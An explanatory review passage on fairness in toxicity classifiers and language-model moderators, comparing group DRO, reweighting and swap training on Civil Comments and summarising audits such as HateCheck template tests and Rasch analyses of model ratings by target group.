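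In May 2026, Surana compared group DRO with reweighting and standard training on 200,000 comments from the Civil Comments dataset, using DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Group DRO treated toxic and harmless comments about the same identity as separate groups. The table's error gap is the error rate on comments about a group minus the error rate on comments that mention no identity, at a threshold of 0.5. The averages are calculated from Surana's figures for seven groups. A low BPSN AUC means the classifier is likely to flag harmless comments about the group, and a low BNSP AUC means it is likely to miss toxic ones.

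| Measure | Standard | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, all comments | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| BPSN AUC, gay or lesbian | 0.801 | 0.917 | 0.896 |
| BPSN AUC, white | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| BNSP AUC, white | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| Error gap, gay or lesbian | 16.5 points | 12.6 points | 13.7 points |
| Error gap, white | 19.9 points | 21.7 points | 20.5 points |
| Average error gap | 10.7 points | 10.8 points | 9.5 points |

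Both methods improved BPSN AUC for all eight identity groups, so harmless comments about these groups were less likely to score higher than toxic comments. But BNSP AUC fell for every group with enough toxic comments to measure it. Like swap training, both methods reduced false alarms but missed more abuse. The classifiers also got no better at telling toxic from harmless comments within a group.

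The improved ranking hardly narrowed the gap in classification errors. Reweighting lowered the error gap for three groups and raised it for four. One reason is that it lowered most harmless comments' scores toward 0 but raised a few close to 1. The average score of harmless comments mentioning white people fell from 0.21 to 0.13, while the share scoring above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 10.4%. The standard model gave "His skin is white like the Clintons" a score of 0.91, and both other models gave it 0.99. A site that automatically deletes only comments scoring above 0.99 would delete no harmless comments about white people, Muslims or gay people with standard training, but between 1.5% and 4.3% of them with either of the other methods.

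Separate thresholds for each group didn't help either. When Surana tried them on the standard model, the gap for white people shrank by 0.2 points and the gap for Muslims grew by 1.9.

This was a weak test of group DRO. At the end of training, comments that mentioned no identity held 83% of the group weight, so the method barely focused on the groups it was supposed to help. The small batch size may be the cause. Nearly every batch of 16 comments includes some that mention no identity, but a given identity is usually absent, and a group can't gain weight from a batch it isn't in. Surana suggests sampling more comments from rare groups.

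### Calibration and abstention

Surana also measured how each kind of training affected calibration. For comments that mention no identity, the first row below gives the average mismatch between scores and the actual share of toxic comments. The other rows show how much larger it was for each group.

| Calibration error | Standard | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identity mentioned | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
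| Extra for white | 0.077 | 0.232 | 0.017 |
| Extra for Black | 0.085 | 0.230 | 0.027 |
| Extra for gay or lesbian | 0.087 | 0.153 | −0.004 |
| Extra for Jewish | 0.134 | 0.160 | 0.011 |

Reweighting roughly tripled the extra error for white and Black people. Very large weights on a few comments may have led the model to memorize those comments and become overconfident. Group DRO removed the differences between groups, but only because its scores became unreliable for every group.

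Some of the extra error in the standard model is probably due to the small sample. The calculation sorts comments into 15 bins by score, and the test set had only 83 comments about Jewish people, so many bins must have been nearly empty. Chance mismatches in those bins always add to the total error. Sample size can't easily explain why reweighting increased the error so much, since all three models were tested on the same comments.

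Calibration matters for abstention, where the classifier decides only the cases it is confident about and leaves the rest to human moderators. With standard training, abstaining on the least confident 30% of comments cut the overall error rate from 5.35% to 0.75%. The benefit varied by group. Abstaining on 20% cut the error gap for Muslims from 9.3 points to 0.8 but left a gap of 13.5 points for white people. The model misclassified many comments about white people with high confidence, so moderators never received them. Abstention worked less well after reweighting, and after group DRO the error rate rose as the model deferred more comments.

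Surana considers reweighting more defensible than the other fairness method, but whether it is depends on how a site uses the scores. Reweighting's better ranking is useful if the site sorts comments for review. If the site deletes comments automatically or relies on the classifier to abstain when it is uncertain, standard training looks safer on this evidence.

### Does group training also stabilize verdicts?

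Few of these experiments can answer this question. Surana and Gupta and colleagues did not test identity swaps on their toxicity classifiers. Their results on detecting which group a post is about are not relevant here, because in that task a swap should change the answer. Schäfer and colleagues altered a few sentences by hand but ran no systematic test.

Zhang and colleagues came closer by testing on templates filled with different identity words, so any gap in error rates must come from the words. But they compared error rates for each word, not verdicts on individual sentences. If one word caused a false alarm in one template and another word caused one in a different template, their error rates would match even though both templates failed the swap test.

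Ashktorab and colleagues measured both individual and group fairness. They trained three BERT models on Civil Comments for practitioners to choose from: a standard one, one trained with SenSeI, and one trained with TFCO to reach a balanced accuracy of at least 95% in each of six groups. They measured prediction consistency over swaps among the usual 50 identity words.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Prediction consistency | Average group difference |
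|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.61% | 49.70% | 6.04 points |
| Individually fair (SenSeI) | 88.29% | 73.62% | 4.51 points |
| Group-fair (TFCO) | 88.3% | 72.25% | 4.60 points |

Training for either individual or group fairness improved both. The two kinds of training produced nearly the same gains and reduced balanced accuracy by the same amount. A plausible reason is that both made the model rely less on identity words, which had caused many of the standard model's false alarms.

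The group-fair model should have done best on group fairness, but it didn't. The 95% requirement applied only to the training data, and at least one minority group in the evaluation fell short of 95% on new comments. If all of them had reached it, they would have been at least 6.7 points above the model's overall 88.3%, and the average difference would have been larger than 4.60. The requirement was also only a minimum, so one group could score 95% and another 100%.

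The paper reports one model of each kind, without repeated runs. In *SenSeI*, consistency varied by four or five points between runs, so the 1.4-point difference between the two fair models could be due to that variation, but a gain of more than 20 points is too large to be explained by it. The fall of about 1.5 points in the group difference is less certain. *SenSeI* found a similar improvement over ten runs, which supports the result for the individually fair model but not for the group-fair model.

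Ashktorab and colleagues also chose their models in a way that favors agreement between the two notions. They tried a range of training settings and kept models that did well on both balanced accuracy and prediction consistency, so the group-fair model may owe some of its consistency to this selection. Selection can't easily account for all of it, because the standard model was selected the same way and reached only 49.70%.

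Both fair models also flagged fewer comments than the standard model. Their non-toxic accuracy was higher, at 94.9%, and they caught about 82% of toxic comments, compared with more than 84% for the standard model. When a classifier flags fewer comments, more comments get a non-toxic verdict in every version, so consistency can rise even if identity words affect the scores as much as before. Raising the standard model's threshold until its non-toxic accuracy also reached 94.9% would have shown how much of the gain came from flagging less.

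## Combining the two kinds of training, and why studies disagree

Ashktorab and colleagues found that training toxicity classifiers for either individual or group fairness improved both kinds of fairness. Chen and colleagues got a different result with comments from the same dataset. Swap training barely changed the difference in accuracy between comments about women and those about men, and training for group fairness made the verdicts depend more on gender words. Using both kinds of training together worked better.

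### Comments about women and men

Chen and colleagues used the comments in the Civil Comments dataset that raters had marked as mentioning women or men. If a comment mentioned both, they assigned it to the gender that more raters had marked, but dropped it if the shares of raters marking each gender differed by 0.5 or less. This left 42,523 comments for training and 5,448 for testing, about 11% of them toxic.

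They fine-tuned BERT five times with each method: standard training, swap augmentation, reweighting, oversampling (repeating underrepresented comments), and undersampling (dropping overrepresented ones). Reweighting and resampling had little to correct because the toxicity rates in the training data were already similar, at 10.0% for comments about women and 12.1% for those about men. The usual reweighting formula therefore gives a toxic comment about women a weight of about 1.09 and one about men a weight of about 0.90.

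The table gives signed gaps in percentage points. A positive group gap means the classifier was more accurate on comments about women than on comments about men. A positive swap gap means it was more accurate when the same comments contained female words than when they contained male words. Figures after ± show the variation between runs.

| Training | Toxic accuracy: group gap | Toxic accuracy: swap gap | Non-toxic accuracy: group gap | Non-toxic accuracy: swap gap |
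|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −2.77 ± 0.67 | 2.33 ± 1.06 | 1.28 ± 0.30 | −0.73 ± 0.11 |
| Swap augmentation | −2.62 ± 2.07 | 0.36 ± 0.57 | 1.52 ± 0.29 | −0.24 ± 0.06 |
| Oversampling | 2.21 ± 0.35 | 5.24 ± 0.42 | 0.20 ± 0.17 | −0.88 ± 0.30 |
| Undersampling | 1.61 ± 1.11 | 4.56 ± 0.63 | 0.37 ± 0.24 | −1.34 ± 0.26 |
| Reweighting | 2.09 ± 0.85 | 4.92 ± 0.53 | 0.39 ± 0.26 | −1.05 ± 0.25 |

Swap augmentation removed 85% of the swap gap in toxic accuracy but left the group gap almost unchanged. Resampling and reweighting roughly doubled the swap gap and reversed the group gap, so that the classifier missed more abuse of men than of women. However, they made non-toxic accuracy more equal between the groups.

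Chen and colleagues write that each kind of training increased bias on the other kind of metric. Their table supports this for resampling and reweighting, but not for swap augmentation. With augmentation, the group gap shrank slightly for toxic accuracy and grew slightly for non-toxic accuracy, and neither change clearly exceeds the variation between runs.

The signs in the table suggest why the two notions conflicted here. The standard classifier caught 2.33 points more abuse when the comments contained female words, yet it caught 2.77 points less of the abuse people had actually written about women. Something else in the comments about women must therefore have made abuse harder to detect, by about 5 points, and the gender words partly made up for this. Resampling and reweighting more than closed the 2.77-point gap, mostly by making the female words count for more.

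Resampling and reweighting also worsened individual fairness in ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, raising the swap gap in toxic accuracy from 1.90 to about 4 points. But the group gap shrank only from −4.60 to between −2.07 and −3.18, so comments about women remained at a disadvantage.

### How the group measure changes the verdict

Chen and colleagues did not report balanced accuracy, but its group gap is the average of the signed toxic and non-toxic gaps. For standard training with BERT, this gives

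(−2.77 + 1.28) / 2 ≈ −0.75

The next table gives this gap for each method, calculated from the published figures. It also shows the larger of the toxic and non-toxic gaps, ignoring signs, which is a common measure of how far a classifier is from equalized odds. The last column is the published difference in the share of comments flagged.

| Training | Balanced accuracy | Larger of the two accuracy gaps | Share flagged |
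|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.75 | 2.77 | −2.79 |
| Swap augmentation | −0.55 | 2.62 | −3.02 |
| Oversampling | 1.21 | 2.21 | −1.21 |
| Undersampling | 0.99 | 1.61 | −1.54 |
| Reweighting | 1.24 | 2.09 | −1.44 |

Resampling and reweighting improved group fairness as measured by equalized odds but worsened it as measured by balanced accuracy. The standard classifier's gaps on toxic and non-toxic comments had opposite signs, so they partly canceled in balanced accuracy. After resampling or reweighting, both gaps favored comments about women, so they added up. The effect also depends on the model, since with ALBERT the same methods narrowed the balanced-accuracy gap from −1.70 to between −0.77 and −1.35.

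Oversampling about halved the difference in the share flagged, but that isn't clearly an improvement. Chen and colleagues point out that even a perfect classifier would have a difference here, because comments about men are more often toxic. If the test data had the same proportions as the training data, a perfect classifier's difference would be about −2.1 points. Standard training was 0.7 points below that figure, and oversampling was 0.9 points above it.

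### Training for both at once

Chen and colleagues combined swap augmentation with each of the other methods. For toxicity, they created the swapped copies, then resampled the originals and the copies separately. They balanced the originals by the gender each comment mentioned and the copies by the gender each mentioned after the swap. In the version with reweighting, the originals kept their weights and every copy had a weight of 1.

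| Training | Toxic accuracy: group gap | Toxic accuracy: swap gap | Non-toxic accuracy: group gap | Balanced accuracy: group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −2.77 ± 0.67 | 2.33 ± 1.06 | 1.28 ± 0.30 | −0.75 |
| Oversampling and swaps | −1.11 ± 0.99 | 0.39 ± 0.46 | 0.79 ± 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Undersampling and swaps | −1.66 ± 1.88 | 0.14 ± 0.70 | 0.57 ± 0.26 | −0.55 |
| Reweighting and swaps | 0.56 ± 1.27 | 1.08 ± 0.74 | 0.62 ± 0.40 | 0.59 |

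All three combinations reduced every gap in the table, though some of the reductions are small compared with the variation between runs. Reweighting with swaps did best on the group gap in toxic accuracy and worst on the swap gap. Oversampling with swaps had the smallest balanced-accuracy gap, but on ALBERT it had the largest of the three, at −1.29.

The order of the steps matters. When Chen and colleagues oversampled first and then added swapped copies, BERT's swap gap in the share flagged fell to 0.01 points, compared with 0.18 for the order they chose. The group gap in the share flagged stayed at −2.73. They suggest that the swap gap may be larger with their chosen order because resampling the originals and the copies separately leaves some comments without their swapped versions. They also suspect that comments mentioning both genders cause problems, because a swap can reverse which gender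 seems to be the main one.

They preferred the order that brought the group gap in the share flagged closer to zero, although a perfect classifier's gap would be −2.1. This particularly affects the choice for reweighting. The gap was −2.30 when each copy had the same weight as its original and −1.76 when every copy had a weight of 1. They chose a weight of 1, but using the original's weight brought the gap slightly closer to −2.1 and halved the swap gap.

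The combinations did not appear to worsen overall ranking. With BERT, their AUC was 0.930 or 0.931, compared with 0.925 for standard training. However, Chen and colleagues published only the differences in toxic accuracy between groups, not the accuracy for each group, so a combination could have narrowed the gap by catching less abuse of both groups. Augmentation also enlarges the training set, while undersampling discards data. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on predicting occupations from biographies, undersampling reduced accuracy by about 0.7 points, with or without swaps.

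### Opposite results for race and religion

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested swap augmentation on comments about race, gender and religion. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on either one of these categories at a time or all three together. The test set had equal numbers of comments about each group and left out insulting names for groups.

Augmentation made verdicts more stable in every case. For race, the average change in the predicted probability under a swap fell by at least two thirds in all four setups. The effect of augmentation on group fairness depended on the category. Each cell below gives the gap before and after augmentation, in percentage points. For race, the gap is the difference between comments about Black and white people. For religion, it is the sum of three groups' distances from their average, so the sizes aren't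 comparable between the two categories.

| Model | Race: false alarms | Race: missed abuse | Religion: false alarms | Religion: missed abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.5 → 5.9 | 10.0 → 18.5 | 5.8 → 5.7 | 30.9 → 24.1 |
| BERT, all categories | 0.0 → 6.4 | 8.4 → 20.4 | 6.2 → 4.7 | 23.5 → 30.2 |
| RoBERTa | 2.8 → 6.4 | 15.5 → 15.9 | 6.6 → 4.1 | 31.6 → 35.7 |
| RoBERTa, all categories | 2.2 → 5.9 | 13.6 → 18.8 | 9.5 → 6.3 | 33.5 → 22.6 |

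In every setup, false alarms became more equal across religious groups, as in most earlier experiments with swap training, but both false alarms and missed abuse became less equal across racial groups. The racial gap in balanced accuracy must also have grown with both BERT models, whichever group each gap favored. For BERT trained on race alone, this gap was at most 5.3 points before augmentation and at least 6.3 points after.

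Wang and colleagues also tried balancing the training data by group and label, an approach similar to Chen and colleagues' resampling. This made verdicts more stable under swaps for religion in all four setups but less stable for race in all four, though one of the decreases was negligible.

A likely reason is that religious words differ more than racial words in how strongly they predict toxicity. In Civil Comments, comments containing "muslim" are toxic much more often than those containing "christian", while the shares for "black" and "white" are almost equal. A classifier trained on this data can learn to treat "muslim" as a sign of toxicity, and removing that association evens out the false alarms. The data gives it much less basis for treating "black" and "white" differently. There may even have been almost no gap in false alarms for race before augmentation because the racial words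 offset differences in the rest of the comments, as the gender words seem to have done in Chen and colleagues' data. Wang and colleagues didn't publish the direction of the gaps, so this can't be checked.

Wang and colleagues had more success penalizing the model for relying on identity words. During training, an explanation method estimates how much each word contributes to the classification, and the loss increases with the contribution of the identity words. With one such method, integrated gradients, BERT's gap between racial groups in missed abuse fell from 8.9 to 2.1 points, and accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. But the gap in false alarms rose from 1.0 to 3.3 points. They chose a separate model for each fairness measure, so the best results for different measures may come from different classifiers.

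They also combined this penalty with swap augmentation and with balancing. Adding the penalty to augmentation reduced the average change under race swaps from 0.55 points to 0.001. They measured only individual fairness for these combinations, so we don't know how much accuracy they lose, if any. No later work seems to have repeated Chen and colleagues' test, which trained a toxicity classifier for both individual and group fairness and measured both.

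### Why the findings conflict

The best-supported explanation is that the studies' standard classifiers had different faults. In the experiments by Ashktorab and colleagues and in *SenSeI*, the standard classifier flagged many harmless comments because of identity words such as "gay", so making it rely less on those words improved both individual and group fairness. Chen and colleagues' standard classifier had no comparable fault. Swapping the gender words in every comment changed the flagged share by only 0.9 percentage points, and those words reduced the gap between groups in accuracy on toxic comments rather than causing it.

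Two comparisons support this explanation, because each was made within a single study that held most other differences constant. Wang and colleagues compared race with religion, and Chen and colleagues compared biographies with toxicity. In the biographies, the gender words and the group gap favored the same gender in most occupations. With BERT, reweighting reduced the typical group gap there from 7.5 to 4.6 points and the typical swap gap from 1.5 to 0.4, but the same method doubled the swap gap for toxicity. The decisive role of the direction of the word's effect is still an inference, because nobody has measured that direction across many groups in a toxicity classifier.

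The number of identity words is a weaker explanation. It could account for the difference between Ashktorab and colleagues, who swapped 50 words, and Chen and colleagues, who swapped only two genders. But training helped both notions in the biographies, which also had only two genders. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues used 77 words and still had mixed results. In their 2020 experiment on Stormfront posts, logit pairing greatly reduced the swap gap on neutral sentences. But when they swapped words only within the same social category, the standard deviation of toxic accuracy across groups fell from 32.4 to 27.8 points, while that of non-toxic accuracy rose from 26.8 to 40.8.

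Studies disagree partly because they use different measures, which can lead to opposite conclusions from the same results. Ashktorab and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which can hide opposite errors. The measures of individual fairness differ too. Chen and colleagues' swap gap averages signed changes, so if a classifier flagged ten new comments after a swap and stopped flagging ten others, the gap would be zero, while prediction consistency would count all 20 as failures. But different measures can't explain the whole conflict, because switching Chen and colleagues' BERT results to balanced accuracy makes resampling and reweighting look worse, not better.

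Differences in context between the groups' comments also help explain why studies disagree. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* used templates that ruled out such differences. Swap training improved equalized odds for every model and reduced the largest difference between groups in the share flagged from 0.38 to between 0.06 and 0.18. *On Bias and Fairness in NLP* (2023) used word replacement to build a test set with the same ratio of toxic to non-toxic comments for each group within a category. Fairness scores were mostly better on this set than on the original, which suggests that differences between the groups' comments caused part of the original gaps.

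Jung and colleagues' results with images are similar. Training on edited copies of photographs, the equivalent of swap augmentation, reduced the share of predictions that changed with a person's apparent sex from 10.3% to 4.7% in one task and from 18.1% to 12.2% in the other. The group gap hardly changed, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment, going from 47.1 to 44.7 points in one task and from 7.7 to 7.9 in the other. It is still unknown how much of the group gap in toxicity classifiers is explained by context, and the amount probably differs between pairs of groups.

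Noise could account for many of the smaller disagreements. If Chen and colleagues' test set had the same proportions as their training set, it contained about 320 toxic comments about women and 270 about men. At a toxic accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about 6.5 points, so the standard classifier's gap of −2.77 could be zero or positive on a new set of comments. The published ± figures don't include this uncertainty, because every run used the same test set. The balanced-accuracy gaps calculated above are also all within their margin of error, which is more than 3 points.

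The increase in the swap gap is more reliable. The swap gap compares two versions of the same comments, so it depends less on which comments are in the test set, and the increase appeared in both BERT and ALBERT. Wang and colleagues found that individual fairness on a validation set of 200 to 500 comments was a useful guide to individual fairness on the test set, but that group fairness on the validation set predicted the models' ranking on the test set no better than chance.

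Other explanations are conjecture for now. Requiring a minimum balanced accuracy for each group, as Ashktorab and colleagues did, may affect identity words differently from resampling, and their way of selecting models favored agreement between individual and group fairness. How researchers collected and labeled the comments could also matter. Anthis and Veitch show that, under their assumptions, individual fairness corresponds to equal flagging rates if the labels contain errors related to the group, to equalized odds if the label affected which cases entered the dataset, and to calibration if the inputs did. Toxicity datasets may have all three problems, so their result can't be used to predict which study should have found agreement.

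### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A single experiment could test most of these explanations if it used the same comments and the same base model throughout. It would include pairs of groups whose identity words differ greatly in how often they appear in toxic comments, such as "gay" and "straight", and pairs whose words hardly differ, such as "black" and "white". Researchers would train classifiers in the standard way, for each notion of fairness alone, and for both together, with at least ten runs of each.

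For every pair, the researchers would separate the identity effect from the composition effect and check whether the two have the same sign. If the starting fault matters, swap training should narrow the group gap where the identity word causes it and widen the gap where the word offsets it. If the number of words matters, the benefit should shrink when the researchers repeat the training with only two words. They could easily check the effect of the measure by calculating every measure from the same predictions.

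The test set would have to be much larger than those used so far. To measure a difference in toxic accuracy to within 2 points, again at an accuracy of 80%, researchers need about 3,100 toxic comments about each group. This is possible for women, since Civil Comments contains roughly 7,300 toxic comments that raters marked as mentioning the female gender. It is not possible for "bisexual", which appears in 22 toxic comments. For such groups, templates are the only practical option, and they can measure only the effect of the word. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* uses fixed sentences in this way and computes a bootstrap interval for each group's gap. For missed hate speech, nearly all the intervals include zero, even with the context held constant.

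## Testing language models used as moderators

A site that moderates comments by prompting a general language model usually can't retrain it, so testing matters even more. Researchers can measure individual and group fairness from the model's answers much as they do for a fine-tuned classifier, but the results also depend on the prompt, chance and the form of the answer.

### From a prompt to a measurement

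A swap test of a language model must change only the identity word in the prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes building two prompts from the same template and content, then comparing the model's output probabilities. Small changes elsewhere in the prompt can shift the answers. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) asked nine language models ten questions about each comment, starting with its sentiment and ending with genocide. When they reversed the order of the questions, four models became significantly less likely to give hateful ratings. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent answers fell by a factor of 1.84. A site should therefore test the exact prompt it uses for moderation.

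A language model can return a verdict, a score or both. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) had models answer (A) to flag a text or (B) to leave it up, and used the probability of (A) as the score. Some services hide these probabilities, so researchers must ask the model for a score, which may not match its verdict. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) asked general models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o for both a score and a verdict. The score at which the verdict changed to hate speech varied with the group mentioned in the sentence. Two versions of a comment could therefore get the same score and opposite verdicts, which can't happen with a classifier that has a single fixed threshold. A fairness test should use whichever output the site acts on.

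Chance matters because language models often pick their outputs at random, in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose a model flags a comment 90% of the time, whichever of seven groups it mentions. If a researcher runs each version once, the probability that all seven verdicts agree is

0.9⁷ + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.48

The comment would fail the consistency test more than half the time, even though the identity word has no effect. Researchers can avoid most of these false failures by having the model always choose its most probable output. When Hu did so, error rates hardly changed between runs. A site that keeps the randomness should run each version of the comment many times and compare how often the model flags each one.

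Rewording alone can also change a verdict. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) measured how often guard models changed their verdicts when a text was paraphrased. The larger version of ShieldGemma changed its verdict on 0.6% of the texts it had confidently rated safe, 50% of those it had scored between 0.25 and 0.75, and 39% of those it had confidently rated unsafe. A swap test that has a language model rewrite whole comments therefore needs a control in which the rewrite keeps the original group.

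Researchers can also use prompts to test how a model treats authors. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) added explicit and implicit markers of the speaker's ethnicity to texts and found that four language models changed some of their hate speech verdicts. Changing the speaker's identity comes closer to testing fairness to individuals than changing the group a comment mentions, although the speaker's identity can legitimately affect the verdict, as with reclaimed slurs.

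### Hate speech is narrower than toxicity

Many audits of language models test for hate speech. HateCheck, a public set of English test sentences, defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people because they belong to one. "You are human garbage" is toxic but isn't hate speech under this definition. Replacing "Muslims" with "journalists" in an insult can therefore stop it from being hate speech without making it less rude.

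Language models don't always distinguish hate speech from other abuse. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song tested four models on HateCheck in September 2026. All four misclassified the same 26 sentences, compared with an expected 2.7 if their errors had been independent. In 24 of the 26, the models labeled abuse of individuals or unprotected targets as hateful. A site that moderates toxicity would be right to flag those 24 sentences.

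The distinction also affects how to interpret a miss. If a model labels a death threat as not hate speech, a site with a separate rule against threats can still remove it.

### The same sentence about seven groups

The main part of Wang and Song's audit used 421 HateCheck templates, each filled in for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Of these templates, 325 are hateful and 96 are not, whichever group they mention. The models received the same short prompt each time and returned a label, a confidence score and a brief reason.

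The audit measures a group's excess error, which is how much more often a model is wrong about that group than about the other six in the same templates:

Δ_g = (1/|T|) × Σ [e_tg − (1/6) × Σ e_th]

Here T is the set of templates, and e_tg is 1 if the model misclassifies template t when it mentions group g and 0 otherwise. The inner sum runs over the six other groups h. If a model misses a hateful sentence only when it is about women, that template adds 1 to the sum for women and −1/6 to the sum for each other group. The seven excess errors always add to zero, so a negative figure doesn't necessarily mean that the model favors that group, since it may just be doing badly on another one.

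Wang and Song calculated excess error separately for hateful and non-hateful templates. The last two columns below cover only the hateful ones.

| Model | Balanced accuracy, all of HateCheck | Templates where the verdict varied by group | Excess misses for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 95.9% | 10.5% | 8.3 points |
| DeepSeek Flash | 96.6% | 6.2% | 4.4 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 96.5% | 2.2% | 1.6 points |
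| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 95.3% | 0.9% | 0.6 points |

The model with the lowest balanced accuracy was the most consistent, so balanced accuracy was not a guide to consistency here. The excess of misses for women was clearly above zero for every model except MiniMax. The only other clear excess was Hy4's 2.9 points for immigrants. The published figures imply that Hy4 missed 30 of the 325 hateful sentences about women, 15 about immigrants, and only about 3 about the other five groups combined. Wang and Song note that fine-tuned BERT classifiers in 2021 had a similar weakness with abuse of women.

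These intervals may be somewhat too narrow because the calculation treats a sentence and its misspelled variant as independent, while Hy4 tended to miss both together. Nine of its misses about women were sentences with altered spelling.

### Why matched templates bring the two notions together

Every group appears in the same templates, so the composition effect is zero and any group gap comes from the identity word. For groups A and B and N hateful templates,

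miss rate(A) − miss rate(B) = (templates missed only for A − templates missed only for B) / N

A template that the model misses for both groups, or for neither, does not affect the gap between the groups' miss rates. If swapping the group mentioned never changes the verdict, that gap must be zero. The same applies to false alarms, so a model that passes the swap test on these templates also satisfies equalized odds on them.

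A model with no group gap can still fail the swap test. If it misses 10 templates only for women and 10 others only for Muslims, the gap between the two groups is zero, but 20 templates get inconsistent verdicts. The group gap measures the net effect of identity, so opposite changes cancel. Hy4's misses canceled little because most of them concerned women.

Averaging the two kinds of accuracy makes the problem look smaller. Hy4's excess false alarm rate for women was −0.3 points, so its balanced accuracy for women was below the average for the other groups by

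(8.3 − 0.3) / 2 = 4.0 points

or about half the gap in missed hate speech.

### What the models gave as reasons

A model's stated reasons can suggest why its verdict changed. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech based on gender identity. Wang and Song searched the models' reasons for both kinds of wording. In 22 of the 30 templates that Hy4 missed for women, it denied that the sentence attacked a group or treated it as personal, but mentioned protected status for at least one other group in the same template. DeepSeek's reasons showed this contrast in 9 of 16 templates.

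This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that labels a sentence non-hateful has to give some reason, and denying that the sentence attacks a group is an obvious one. The reason may also have little to do with how the model chose the label, so Wang and Song treat it only as the model's stated criterion.

Some swaps may also be asymmetric. DeepSeek and GLM missed "I really am just going to murder that woman" but flagged the version with "that trans person". "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone, whatever the speaker's motive, while "that trans person" draws attention to the identity, so a reader could reasonably see only the second as an attack on a group. But this doesn't justify missing "Women are just so sickening", as Hy4 also did. Relabeling the templates that refer to individuals would show how much of the gap remains.

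### Adding a definition

The models might have missed hate against women because the prompt didn't define hate speech. Wang and Song therefore repeated the test with HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. The excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, and barely changed for GLM. The definition may have helped, but neither fall was statistically significant. The interval for DeepSeek also includes a fall of 4.1 points, which would nearly close its gap.

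Adding the definition made Hy4 worse for immigrants. The definition lists national or ethnic origin but not immigration status, and the model missed 13 sentences it had previously caught, on the grounds that immigrants weren't on the list. The excess rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. An operator who pastes in a legal or policy definition should check which groups it leaves out.

Sending uncertain cases to human moderators wouldn't close the gap for women either, because the models were about as confident in their errors about women as in their errors about other groups. MiniMax stated a confidence of at least 0.9 in 84% of its errors.

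### False alarms shrink when the sentences match

Across all of HateCheck, GLM flagged 10.4% of non-hateful sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On the matched templates, the excess for Black people was only 3.6 points. Much of the original difference came from sentences with reclaimed slurs, which account for 8 of the model's 13 false alarms about Black people. HateCheck has such sentences for only some groups, so the comparison across the whole suite partly reflected differences in which sentences were tested for each group.

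The 3.6-point figure comes from at most five sentences and has a 95% interval from 0.2 to 7.8. The audit has only 96 non-hateful templates, too few to rule out moderate differences in false alarms. The reclaimed slurs also matter in themselves, because a site using this model would still remove posts containing them.

MiniMax had a different fault. It flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quote hate speech to challenge it, at about the same rate for every group, so a swap test can't detect the problem.

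All these results come from short English sentences written for testing, which lack the slang, context and ambiguity of real comments. All four models come from Chinese developers, and the audit used only two versions of one prompt. HateCheck has been public since 2021, so the models' training data may include some of its sentences.

### Comparing models with human raters

Sachdeva and Boudol used real comments and a wider range of models. They asked nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, the ten questions that people had answered about each comment in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. The study covered 5,990 comments for which most human raters agreed on the target group.

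The analysis uses Rasch measurement, a statistical method that separates the properties of the item someone is rating from the strictness of the rater. It models the odds that a rater chooses answer k over the next less hateful answer:

log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k − β

The comment's hatefulness θ and the question's difficulty δ come from the human ratings. α is the model's general tendency to avoid rating comments as hateful, and τ_k is the additional threshold for answer k. β is the model's extra tendency to avoid hateful ratings when the comment targets a particular group. If β is 0.4, the odds of the model choosing the more hateful answer fall by a factor of about 1.5, so a model that would otherwise choose it half the time does so 40% of the time.

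The nine models and 14 groups give 126 values of β, of which 82 differed significantly from zero. Chance alone would produce about 6 at the usual 5% level. All nine models were more likely than expected to classify comments targeting Muslims as hateful, and most were also more likely to do so for comments targeting Jewish people. They were generally less likely than expected to classify comments targeting gay people as hateful, although older classifiers were known for flagging comments too readily when they contained the word "gay". For comments targeting Black people, more capable models were generally less likely than expected to find hate, and less capable models were more likely.

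This is evidence that the results differ between groups, but not that group identity causes the difference. The analysis adjusts for how hateful people found each comment but not for the kind of abuse, so a language model that is poor at recognizing insinuations would seem lenient toward hate against any group that receives many of them. The analysis also treats the human ratings as the standard. If people underestimate hate against Muslims, a language model that treats every group alike will seem to overestimate it.

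The study collected one answer for each pair of question and comment, with randomness left on. The randomness is unlikely to explain so many significant results, but one answer per pair isn't enough to show how stable the verdict on any single comment is.

### Commercial moderation services

Two audits of commercial moderation services reached nearly opposite conclusions. *Lost in Moderation* tested five services in 2024 and found that Google's was the least accurate overall, while OpenAI's seemed the least biased in swap tests. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) found that Google's was the fairest of four services and OpenAI's the least fair.

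Their measures explain much of the disagreement. Achara and Chhabra used demographic parity (equal flagging rates), which ignores whether the flags are correct. Google's service flagged far more comments than the others. In *Lost in Moderation*, it flagged 58% of harmless Civil Comments, and 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people in another dataset, although half of the 400 were harmless. A service that flags most comments about every group can easily have similar rates for all of them. Random flagging also did very well on demographic parity.

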